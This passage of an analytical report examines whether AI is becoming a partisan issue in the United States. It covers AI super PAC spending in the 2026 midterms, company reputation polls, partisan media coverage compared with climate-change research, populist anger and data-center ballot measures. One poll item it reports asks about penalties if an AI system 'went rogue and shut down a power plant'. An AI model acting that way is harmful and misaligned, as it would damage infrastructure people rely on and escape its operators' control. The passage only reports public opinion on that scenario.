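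### Where the election money went

Most of the industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. The totals depend on what is counted. The Campaign Legal Center found that AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to committees and nonprofits by September 2026, but much of that was never spent on candidates. After the election, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cited a tracker that put AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage uses another tracker, which puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that want lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation.

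Each committee's choice of party is more informative than its total.

| Committee | What it wants | Money | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one national law | At least $75 million raised | Supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by October |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | $40 million from Anthropic to its nonprofit arm, plus gifts to its super PACs | Supported both parties |
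| Meta's four committees | State politicians who are friendly to AI | $65 million, of which Meta took back $25 million | Supported both parties |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Support for AI | About $2 million in four Senate races | Supported Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger regulation | $11.7 million raised, including its nonprofit arm | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat |
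| Tomorrow Together | Attention to Republicans' record on AI | $4 million planned for four House races | Opposed six Republicans |

About five in eight of the candidates Leading the Future supported were Republicans. That is close to the Republican share of oil and gas donations in the early 1990s, before the parties' voters divided over climate, though the earlier figure is a share of dollars rather than candidates. The network runs a separate super PAC for each party, and told Curi that AI legislation will need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition.

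Public First has the same structure. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, but Anthropic's own money is harder to connect to elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit arm from spending the company's gifts on elections.

Meta concentrated its political spending on the states. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes one new committee for Republicans and another for Democrats, alongside two that already existed. Meta said it was worried about a "patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Quartz. The first money went to legislative races in Illinois and to Texas, where Meta was building three data centers and supported Republicans. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state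 primaries. Anastasakos (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that in October Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million.

The smaller committees were more partisan. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Democrats such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". An industry that wanted to make AI a Republican cause would run many such advertisements, but the group spent only $81,000 in that race. The director of Guardrails Alliance, by contrast, told Curi that Democrats should step in boldly because Republican leaders disagree with most Americans on AI. Some in the party object that the group's attacks on Democrats could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

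These figures leave out Elon Musk, the largest donor with an AI company. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that Musk gave more than $400 million in the midterms, about five times what all the AI super PACs spent, and that much of it helped Republicans. Counting his donations as AI money would make the industry look overwhelmingly Republican, but he has many other businesses and political causes, and he also backed the slowdown.

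### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over AI was between Democrats. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires AI safety standards, and then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024. Weigel writes that Bores was far from leading the race at the time and that the attack helped his campaign.

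Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Both men were Democrats, so the race gave voters no reason to think of AI safety as one party's cause.

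Sledge thinks the industry may have decided to keep a lower profile because of this race. By late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Curi reports that the Public First and Leading the Future networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, on advertisements that mostly avoided AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements may deepen the general hostility between the parties, but voters could not learn a party's position on AI from them.

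The money could still have influenced what candidates were willing to say. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who donated to candidates of both parties, told Curi he gave because he feared politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich committee threatened them. If industry money had silenced both Democrats and Republicans, it would have weakened the partisan cues on AI.

### Who won in November

The industry spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate. Leading the Future's super PACs spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the count, and she lost. Gage lists two more competitive races in which the network backed a Republican, and those candidates also lost.

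These results do not look like a verdict on the industry once the candidates are separated by party. The table covers the candidates Gage names for each network and leaves out most of Leading the Future's wins, which were in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Five of Public First's nine candidates won, compared with one of the industry network's four. But a larger share of Public First's candidates were Democrats, and within each party the two networks' candidates had nearly the same record. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer.

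The numbers are small, but they fit a very strong year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote the day after the election that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. He thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Every candidate that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost, but all except one were Republicans.

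Politicians may conclude that the AI industry's support loses votes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' opposition to data centers with helping to decide key races. Stan reports that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If Democrats draw this lesson, they may refuse the industry's support in 2028, which would leave it with mostly Republican allies. Fossil-fuel donations became almost entirely Republican over two decades, and AI donations could make the same shift much faster.

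### Whether the companies are becoming partisan symbols

The Axios Harris poll asks Americans to rate the reputations of the 100 most visible companies. OpenAI's average score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and two years later it was 12 points higher. Axios reports that the partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These gaps are differences between average scores, so they aren't comparable with the percentage gaps in polls on AI risk.

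John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that large technology companies had leaned left in the poll for a decade and that almost all the AI companies had since shifted right. The direction of that shift fits the partisan gap on AI risk, because people who distrust the companies have more reason to worry about what they build. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

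Anthropic is the exception, with a difference of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, it angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If voters took sides in that dispute by party, Democrats should like Anthropic much more than Republicans do. The small difference could mean that most people never heard about the dispute or did not see it in party terms. Alternatively, the dispute may have kept Republicans from becoming more favorable to Anthropic, as they did to other AI companies. Axios gives no earlier figure for Anthropic, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

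Anthropic's reputation ranked 15th overall and OpenAI's 68th. A company whose chief executive warns loudly about AI can therefore be popular in both parties, at least for a time. The next Harris poll will be a better test of this because, according to Curi, Trump's allies had begun a new line of attack on Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety by October.

Campaign advertisements in 2026 were better evidence that the companies' owners are becoming symbols. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about holding technology companies accountable in 136 Democratic campaigns for Congress or governor. Between 2020 and 2024, it found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. One 2026 advertisement linked Nevada's Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, to Musk, another linked an Arizona congressman to Jeff Bezos, and a third attacked a Nebraska senator over tax breaks for Meta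 and Mark Zuckerberg. Tech Oversight campaigns for regulation and openly wants Democrats to continue these attacks, so it has reason to count generously. Most of the advertisements were about the cost of living or corruption, and only some warned about AI.

Republicans also have complaints about the companies, which makes a clean partisan split harder. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes conservative anger over chatbots that lean liberal and liberal anger over the companies' closeness to Trump. The researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Most of the mainstream ones that answered still leaned left, despite a Trump order against "woke" AI in government. Only Musk's Grok had moved clearly to the right, and one quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal." The companies' executives courted a Republican president, but most of their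 products gave conservatives little reason to see the companies as allies.

The order of events suggests that the companies' ties to Trump influenced opinion more than their election spending did. Leading the Future began in August 2025, after Pew had found that Republicans' concern about AI had fallen to the Democrats' level. Annenberg's poll found the 24-point gap over regulation early in 2026, before most of the campaign advertisements ran. The industry donated to Trump's inauguration, and its leaders appeared with him in public, before both polls, so these ties could have influenced the results. But Trump began promoting AI in the same months, and no survey has separated the effect of his cues from the effect of the companies' behavior.

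Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* that the companies were mostly trying to win favor with whoever was in power. If so, they may now court the Democrats who control Congress. Oil companies could not easily do that once Democrats wanted to replace their main product, but few Democrats want to get rid of AI. If Republicans and Democrats still view OpenAI differently even after its executives have made peace with Democrats, the company will have become a partisan symbol, as oil companies did.

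## Whether partisan media tell different stories about AI

Conservative and liberal news outlets gave very different accounts of climate change, and there is fairly good evidence that Fox News made its viewers less concerned about it. Conservative and liberal outlets also stress different dangers of AI, but those differences have not always matched the partisan gap, and some conservative hosts are among the most outspoken critics of AI companies. No study appears to have measured how this coverage affects public opinion on AI.

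### How partisan news can widen a gap

Partisan journalists can persuade their audience through their choice of stories, guests and arguments. They can also relay party leaders' cues to people who would otherwise miss them, as when a host replays a president's remark all evening without adding any argument. If outlets mainly persuade, their coverage could divide the public on AI even while politicians ignore the subject. If they mainly relay cues, their coverage should change when the leaders' messages do.

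Even persuasive coverage widens the gap only to the extent that Democrats and Republicans watch different channels. Suppose that watching Fox regularly makes people 10 points less likely to worry about some danger, and that 30% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats watch it regularly. Fox then widens the gap by

10 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 2.5 points.

If liberal channels have the opposite effect on a mirror-image audience, the total gap is 5 points. To produce a 24-point gap, each side's channels would have to change their regular viewers' answers by 48 points. The hypothetical audiences are also larger than the evidence suggests. *Media Slant and Public Policy Views* (Djourelova, Durante and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 14% of Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Cable news could still have a larger effect if viewers pass on what they hear or if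 clips spread online.

The effect of partisan news on opinion is hard to measure because people choose their news. If Fox viewers worry less than other people, Fox may have reassured them, or they may have chosen Fox because they already agreed with its hosts. Researchers can compare viewers and non-viewers of the same party, age and education, but the two groups may still have held different views before the viewers started watching.

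### The evidence from climate

*Climate on Cable* (Feldman, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) studied both cable news coverage of global warming and its audience. The Wilson Quarterly's *Climate Patterns* gives the study's figures for 2007 and 2008. On Fox, 60% of the airtime about global warming featured attacks on mainstream climate science, 20% reflected the mainstream science and 20% was mixed or neutral. On CNN and MSNBC, more than 70% of segments reflected the mainstream science and most of the rest were neutral.

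The researchers also surveyed about 2,100 Americans. According to Big Think, Fox viewers were more doubtful about climate change, and CNN and MSNBC viewers were more concerned, even after the researchers controlled for party and other influences. Republicans' opinions varied with the channel they watched. The channels may have persuaded them, but Republicans who already accepted climate science may also have been more likely to choose CNN.

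The blogger dana1981 (2013), in *Fox News found to be a major driving force*, describes a panel study that surveyed the same group of more than 1,000 Americans in 2008 and 2011. The results suggested that Fox News and the radio host Rush Limbaugh lowered their audience's trust in scientists, and that people who trusted scientists less were then less likely to believe in global warming. Other news sources had the opposite effect.

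This is better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't settle whether Fox viewing or distrust of science came first. Popular Science's *Watching Fox News Increases Distrust In Climate Science* points out that conservatives had been losing faith in science since before Fox launched in 1996. The researchers modeled only the effect of media use on trust, so they could not rule out that distrust led people to watch Fox.

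The strongest evidence comes from Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), which used accidental differences in Fox's cable channel number to estimate the network's effect on voting. People tend to look through channels from the lowest number up, so they watch a news channel more if it is number 25 than if it is number 65. When Fox's number was lower by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between places, people watched about 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week. Among people who watched more because of the channel number, the extra viewing raised the Republican presidential vote by an estimated 0.3 percentage points.

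The method works only if a channel's number affects opinion solely through viewing. Fox and MSNBC entered cable markets in the late 1990s, and their numbers depended largely on which slots local cable companies had free. Djourelova and colleagues checked that the numbers were unrelated to how an area had voted in 1996, before the channels arrived. They compared the numbers with more than 120,000 answers to a survey question about climate change, on a scale from 1 ("not occurring") to 5 ("immediate action is necessary").

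People were less concerned about climate change where Fox had a lower channel number and more concerned where MSNBC did. To estimate how viewing itself affected opinion, the researchers essentially divided the difference in concern by the difference in viewing that the channel number produced. They estimated that one standard deviation more Fox viewing in a county lowered climate concern by 0.17 points (with a margin of error of about 0.11), as if 17 of every 100 people had moved down one step on the scale. They gave no such estimate for MSNBC because its channel number changed viewing too little.

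The ordinary comparison of viewing and opinion, without the channel numbers, gave an effect of 0.013 points. The more careful method, which uses the channel numbers, gave an effect 13 times as large, when it should have found none if self-selection fully explained the link between Fox and climate doubt. Djourelova and colleagues explain that people who watch Fox because of its channel number probably have weaker political views than its loyal audience and are easier to persuade. But the channel number changes viewing only slightly, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

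These estimates come from comparing people of the same party and ideology. They show that cable news changes opinion about climate, but not how much of the partisan gap it caused.

### What outlets have emphasized about AI

The channels have very different political leanings. The 2026 study *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* scores them on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers are more conservative. Fox's median score ranged from 68 to 81 and CNN's from 31 to 51, while ABC, NBC and CBS stayed at about 50. In early 2020, though, all the cable channels briefly moved towards neutral as COVID-19 began to spread. Channels with very different leanings can therefore cover a new danger in similar ways at first.

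The earliest signs of a difference on AI came from coverage of facial recognition. *Recognize the bias?* (Shaikh and Moran, 2022) analyzed 451 articles from 23 American outlets. Left-leaning outlets focused more on ethical problems with the technology, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about its abuse by foreign governments and its benefits, such as helping the police. AI companies were the main source of information for journalists on both sides, which may have made the coverage more similar.

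Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere found a similar difference in tone across AI coverage in general, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023). They used a program to score the emotional tone of more than 7,500 articles from May 2019 to May 2021, and found that liberal outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones. Yi stressed to PsyPost that the research was descriptive.

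Yet Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats at the time, according to Pew's 2021 survey. If the tone of the news had strongly influenced opinion, Democrats should have been more worried. This is a weak test, because most people were probably reading very little about AI then, but it is a reason not to infer what voters think from what their newspapers print.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 7,893 articles about harms from AI that 69 American news sites published between January 2022 and October 2024, the period when chatbots became popular. The researchers used a language model to sort the harms into categories and checked a sample of the results by hand. They took each outlet's political leaning from an independent website's ratings. The table shows the percentage of articles that mentioned each kind of harm.

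| Kind of harm | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the economy, society or the environment | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination more often, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. Some of their articles about misuse warned that the government would "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets warned that extremists would use AI to spread far-right ideas. Conservative and liberal readers could therefore become equally worried about AI while blaming each other's side, and a survey question about overall concern would show no gap between them.

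The outlets also differed on the safety of AI systems themselves. Left-wing articles focused on unreliable chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-wing articles focused on human extinction and loss of control. That fits Pew's 2023 finding that Republicans were still more concerned than Democrats. But Allaham and colleagues gave examples of this difference without counting how common it was, and they had only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets. Every article in the sample described a harm, so the shares can't show which side warned about AI more often.

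*American Paranoia* (CaMP Anthropology, 2024), by contrast, argues that Fox News and *The New York Times* described AI in equally paranoid terms. It interprets the coverage and gives no comparable counts, but the two accounts are compatible, since outlets can be equally alarmed about different things.

Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, found that since ChatGPT's release Fox has presented the risks of AI mainly as a threat from China, as ideological overreach by the left and as something individuals must guard against themselves. None of these framings suggests strict rules for American AI companies. A viewer who accepted all of them could worry a great deal about AI and still oppose regulation, which may help explain why the partisan gap has been larger on regulation than on whether AI will harm the country. Hansen studied only Fox, and there seem to be no comparable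 studies of MS NOW (formerly MSNBC), talk radio or podcasts.

Partisan outlets may also have changed their tone on AI when the presidency changed hands. Carroll (2025), in *Media Bias Alert*, compared CNN and Fox reports on Biden's and Trump's executive orders on AI and concluded that each outlet's tone depended on who held power. The evidence is weak because Carroll was a graduate student comparing a handful of articles. If the pattern is general, news coverage could be one way the White House effect reaches voters.

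### Disagreement among conservative hosts

In September 2026, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic with a dire public warning was in the national news, and Trump called such fears a hoax. Within a day, Fox had relayed his message to its audience. A live blog by Mack and Compton (2026), *Bipartisan, big tech push for AI regulation comes as Trump claims 'hoax'*, reported his comparison of these fears to past climate "scams", although its headline also mentioned support for regulation from both parties and the industry. On Fox News Radio, the host Will Cain asked whether the alarm was a "psy-op" in *Trump Says the Fear Over AI Is a Hoax. Is He Right?* (2026).

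Three days later, a column on Fox's website, *BROADCAST BIAS* (Graham, 2026), compared the AI warnings on ABC and NBC to earlier "global warming panic". The conservative media critic Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, accused the networks of campaigning for regulatory capture, an accusation Sacks later made against Amodei. Such criticism could make conservatives distrust broadcast news on AI even when its reporting is no more partisan than usual.

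Some of Fox's best-known hosts seem to have been arguing against their own audience. *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026) reports that Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Cain pushed back when data centers became an issue in the midterms. Decoding Fox News, a newsletter that monitors the channel, reviewed 20 hours of Fox programs from the week ending September 20 and also found hosts defending the AI industry. Both sources are hostile to Fox, and 20 hours is about an eighth of a week's airtime. But if they are right, the hosts were not simply repeating what their viewers already believed, contrary to what the self-selection argument would suggest.

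*The Daily Wire*, another conservative outlet, attacked the researcher's credibility. In *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, its writer complained that the researcher had worked at Anthropic only briefly, lacked an impressive technical background and seemed to have joined intending to quit. Such attacks could matter because the climate panel study suggests that conservative media changed beliefs about warming partly by reducing trust in the people who warned about it. The people who warn about AI include the heads of AI companies, whom many conservatives already distrust.

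Other conservatives gave their audiences the opposite message. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts the podcast *War Room*, appeared with Bernie Sanders at a summit in Washington the day after Trump's remark. They agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that the federal government was acting too slowly (Barrett, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*).

An essay in Blaze Media's quarterly magazine criticizes technology giants that warn about advanced AI and present themselves as the only ones fit to control it. The essay favors AI that anyone can run and modify. A reader persuaded by it would distrust OpenAI as much as Bannon does but would probably oppose the licenses and limits that many safety advocates want.

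Fox's coverage has varied. Its journalists interviewed the former Anthropic researcher, and in April its website published Balara's report of a poll in which most voters thought AI hurt privacy and job creation. In November, the host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial intelligence" after Trump had criticized her for not saying "super intelligence", according to Political Wire's *Fox News Host Disregards Trump Criticism on Using ‘AI’* (2026). That dispute was about a name, so it shows only that hosts don't adopt every phrase the president prefers.

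Conservative media are therefore more divided over AI than Fox was over climate in 2007 and 2008. This division matters less if most Republicans hear Fox's hosts and few hear Bannon. It also matters less for the partisan gap if Democrats hear mostly warnings, but there is too little research on liberal outlets' recent AI coverage to know whether they do.

### Whether the coverage changed opinion

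Fox's defense of AI in September would tend to widen the partisan gap, but it came at least six months after Annenberg found a 24-point gap over regulation. It overlapped with YouGov's September poll on how serious AI's risks are, but the hosts were repeating Trump's message that same week, so nobody can separate their influence on the answers from his. Explaining the earlier gap would require month-by-month data on how Fox and its competitors covered AI in 2025.

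A poll that recorded where people get their news could help test whether conservative outlets influence opinion about AI. If they do, Republicans who rely on Fox should be less worried about AI than Republicans who listen to Bannon. No published AI poll seems to allow this comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, for example, does not break its results down by news source. Even a large difference between the two audiences might exist because Republicans who were already worried about AI chose to listen to Bannon.

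To test whether watching Fox affects views on AI, researchers could pay a random selection of regular Fox viewers to watch another channel for a month, then compare their views with those of regular viewers who weren't paid to switch. The channel-number method could also work, but channel numbers affect viewing so little that researchers would need a very large survey. Djourelova and colleagues had many years of survey answers about climate change, but few large surveys asked about AI before 2023.

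## Populist anger at AI companies and data centers

Opponents of climate policy presented scientists, United Nations bodies and environmental regulators as an elite imposing its wishes on ordinary people, so distrust of elites led people to doubt the danger of climate change. AI companies are the most visible elite in the debate over AI, and distrust of them mostly makes people more worried about the technology. Politicians in both parties attacked data centers in 2026, and voters restricted them almost everywhere they had the chance. But few voters said the issue decided their vote, and much of the anger was about electricity bills and land rather than the dangers of AI.

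### How populism fed doubt about climate change

Hostility to elites does not in itself imply any view about the climate, yet right-wing populists are often hostile to climate policy. *Right wing populism and the climate change agenda* (Lockwood, 2018) compares two explanations for this hostility to climate policy.

The first explanation, which he calls structuralist, is about economic interests. Globalization and automation hurt industrial workers, many of whom turned to populist parties. Some work in industries that burn a lot of fossil fuel, so climate policy threatens their jobs, and carbon taxes cut into incomes that have barely grown.

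Lockwood finds this explanation unconvincing. Coal mining provides at most 0.5% of jobs even in Poland and Australia. Right-wing populists have also done well in northern European countries that protect workers, and they oppose climate policy even in countries with no significant fossil fuels. Hardship alone also cannot explain why voters choose right-wing populists over left-wing ones, who are generally not hostile to climate policy.

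Lockwood prefers an ideological explanation. Right-wing populists are usually nationalists and social conservatives who see the elite as liberal and cosmopolitan. Climate policy fits this view of the elite because distant international bodies negotiate it and few voters can check the science. Populists also tend to believe that special interests have corrupted the elite, and they can see climate scientists and environmentalists as such interests. In his account, immigration is the main target and climate policy is "collateral damage".

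In *The role of populist attitudes in explaining climate change skepticism* (2020), the political scientist Robert Huber tested whether distrust of elites matters independently of right-wing views. He used British data because Britain's parties had not divided over climate as America's had, so voters were less likely to be repeating their party's position. Among about 4,100 people surveyed in April and May 2016, those with strong populist attitudes were less likely to believe that humans cause climate change and more likely to say that environmental protection had gone too far.

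The pattern was similar on the left and the right, and it held after Huber controlled for ideology, party, education and other characteristics, though ideology was the stronger predictor. Huber argues that people judge a message partly by who sends it, so those who distrust the elite reject its warnings. But a single survey can't show that the distrust came first.

Distrust of elites may not be the main cause of climate denial. In samples of 1,587 and 909 people, Jylhä (2020) found in *Right-Wing Populism and Climate Change Denial* that the strongest predictor of denial was an index of views such as opposition to multiculturalism and feminism. Some of the apparent effect of populism may therefore come from other beliefs that right-wing populists hold.

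The timing in the United States also fits the theory poorly. Lockwood thinks the Tea Party, a populist movement, probably drove a surge of climate skepticism among Republicans at the end of the 2000s. But when the Tea Party began in 2009, Gallup's polls already showed a wide partisan gap on whether warming had begun, and that gap hardly grew between 2008 and 2016. Unless earlier populist attacks on scientists did much to open the gap, populism better explains why it grew under Trump than why it first appeared.

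### Who counts as the elite on AI

If people reject whatever the elite tells them, the effect on AI opinion depends on whom they regard as the elite.

| Target of the anger | Who counts as the elite | Likely effect of distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | Scientists, UN bodies, environmental regulators | Doubt about the danger and opposition to rules |
| AI companies | Executives and investors | Worry about AI and support for rules |
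| AI safety | Safety researchers, their donors and regulators | Doubt about the danger and opposition to rules |

Anger at AI companies is widespread. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, describes what the commentator Ezra Klein calls "AI populism", the view that AI is an elite project that people should resist. Winsor cites a Navigator Research poll of battleground areas in which 65% agreed with a statement that AI executives are part of a corrupt elite, profit from addictive products and use the money to manipulate politics. Some respondents might have agreed with the statement because they believed only one of these charges, so 65% probably overestimates how many believe all of them.

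Both of Lockwood's explanations suggest that right-wing populists should worry about AI. Climate policy threatened some workers' jobs and raised their bills, whereas AI itself does both, so the same workers have a reason to want it regulated. And nationalists who dislike a liberal, cosmopolitan elite can easily see Silicon Valley as part of it.

These explanations fit Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, when Republicans were more worried than Democrats, but they don't fit 2026. Populist anger at the companies has probably kept the current gap smaller by keeping many Republicans worried. It could widen the gap only if it affected Democrats more than Republicans, which is possible now that the companies are close to Trump. Democrats can see the companies and the administration as a single elite, while Republicans who attack the companies are also criticizing a president most of their party supports.

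The competing frame is closer to the one that climate skeptics used. It portrays people who warn of catastrophe as "doomers" with rich backers, and proposals for regulation as attempts by insiders to control a technology that should belong to everyone. Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" and Vlasto's attack on effective altruism fit this frame. Trump has added a foreign enemy by blaming public hostility to data centers on Chinese interference, according to *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026).

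This frame has a disadvantage that its climate counterpart did not. Most voters have never met an AI safety researcher, but they use the companies' products and may live near their data centers. The frame's proponents also have to explain why company executives give some of the same warnings as the "doomers". They can explain it by accusing the companies of seeking regulatory capture, but that gives voters another reason to distrust the companies.

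### What the Institute for Family Studies asked

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and family life, has produced some of the most widely quoted evidence that Trump's voters reject his AI policy. It had publicly warned against preemption, meaning a federal law that blocks states from regulating AI. In 2025 it ran three polls on preemption, each of 1,000 to 2,000 people, and reported overwhelming opposition in both parties.

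*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a larger survey of almost 6,200 people, which combined a national sample with extra interviews in Michigan and five Republican states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah. The institute published the report under its own name, and the report does not name an outside funder or the polling company.

One part tested messages. Respondents read statements by five prominent people, in random order and without the speakers' names.

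| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral judgment and develop systems that respect life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and helps a rich and powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve the quality of life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US must help its companies win by cutting red tape and building more AI infrastructure than anyone | 35% |
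| Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Toscano and Stone conclude that praise of AI has limited appeal and that more people agree with calls for care, or even with condemnation. But the Pope asks developers to be moral, which few people would oppose and any AI company could endorse. Andreessen's statement is unusually extreme, and nearly as many people disagreed with it (31%) as agreed. The fairest comparison is between Hawley's statement, the only populist one, and Altman's, the most popular of the optimistic ones. Hawley's led by 6 points, and fewer than half of voters agreed with it.

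These figures are for all voters, so they don't show how Trump's voters responded. None of the five statements attacked safety advocates, so the survey also can't show which of the two anti-elite frames is more persuasive.

The survey also included an experiment in which each respondent considered a Democratic or a Republican candidate, chosen at random, who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor at predicting their own votes, but random assignment makes it fair to compare the positions.

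Liability for harm to children was popular with both parties' voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral on preemption, but those in the most Republican states opposed candidates who supported it, while those in Democratic states favored Republican candidates who did. On power plants, the penalty for Republicans in Republican states was "extremely modest" at most. The title of the institute's summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, is much broader than these findings, since it fits the result on preemption but not the one on power plants.

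The institute's earlier polls show how much the choice of example can affect the results. In September 2025, it reported that Americans favored AI safeguards for children by 9 to 1. One question was whether to ban chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors, which almost nobody would defend. In the later survey, 63% opposed AI companions for children in general, though some of them would allow exceptions. Both results may be accurate, but only the second is much use for judging how people view an ordinary product.

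Toscano and Stone asked whether companies should face major penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 69% said yes. Almost the same share, 70%, wanted penalties if AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Voters seem willing to punish companies for losing control of an AI system, at least after it causes damage, though the question didn't measure how likely they thought a loss of control was.

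### Data centers on the ballot

Candidates in both parties ran against data centers in 2026. Garekar reports that Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, compared them to the big companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up". Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor there, proposed a moratorium and called the Democratic incumbent the nation's "biggest data centre cheerleader".

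Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters also decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, and that opponents of data centers won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring reviews of large projects.

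*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a broader count with similar results, covers 47 measures in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side favoring restrictions won 46 of the 47, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Support depended on how concrete the question was. It averaged 81% when voters were simply asked whether they wanted data centers, 79% when the vote was about a specific project, and 51% when it was about rules for the approval process that never mentioned data centers.

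These places were not typical of the country, because towns where nobody objected had no reason to hold a vote. In Trenton, Ohio, for example, a resistance group formed after developers proposed projects there, and the group collected the signatures for a ban, according to Costello and Nissley (2026), in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*. But exit polls, which interview voters from everywhere, also found strong opposition. In the CBS News poll, 76% opposed a data center in their own community.

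Lundry gives the CBS figures by party as 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. The 25-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is slightly larger than any of the partisan gaps on AI's pace, regulation or seriousness. But Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Newsweek that Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed in their votes on data centers.

Both can be true, because every town contains members of both parties. Suppose that one town is 70% Republican and 30% Democratic, another is the reverse, and everyone votes as the CBS poll suggests. Opposition would be

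- 0.7 × 62 + 0.3 × 87 = 69.5% in the Republican town
- 0.3 × 62 + 0.7 × 87 = 79.5% in the Democratic town

The towns differ by only 10 points, and differences in the wording of the measures could easily hide a gap that small. Comparing each precinct's results on the measures with its votes for candidates would be a better test, but no published analysis seems to do this.

Humans First, the conservative group that protests against data centers, compared candidates' midterm results in 1,540 counties in 16 states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Counties with large data centers moved 2.2 points further towards the Democrats than other counties in the same states. Among counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points, the difference was 2.1 points. In counties where projects were only proposed, the difference was 1.1 points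 after adjusting for population, race, past voting and other characteristics.

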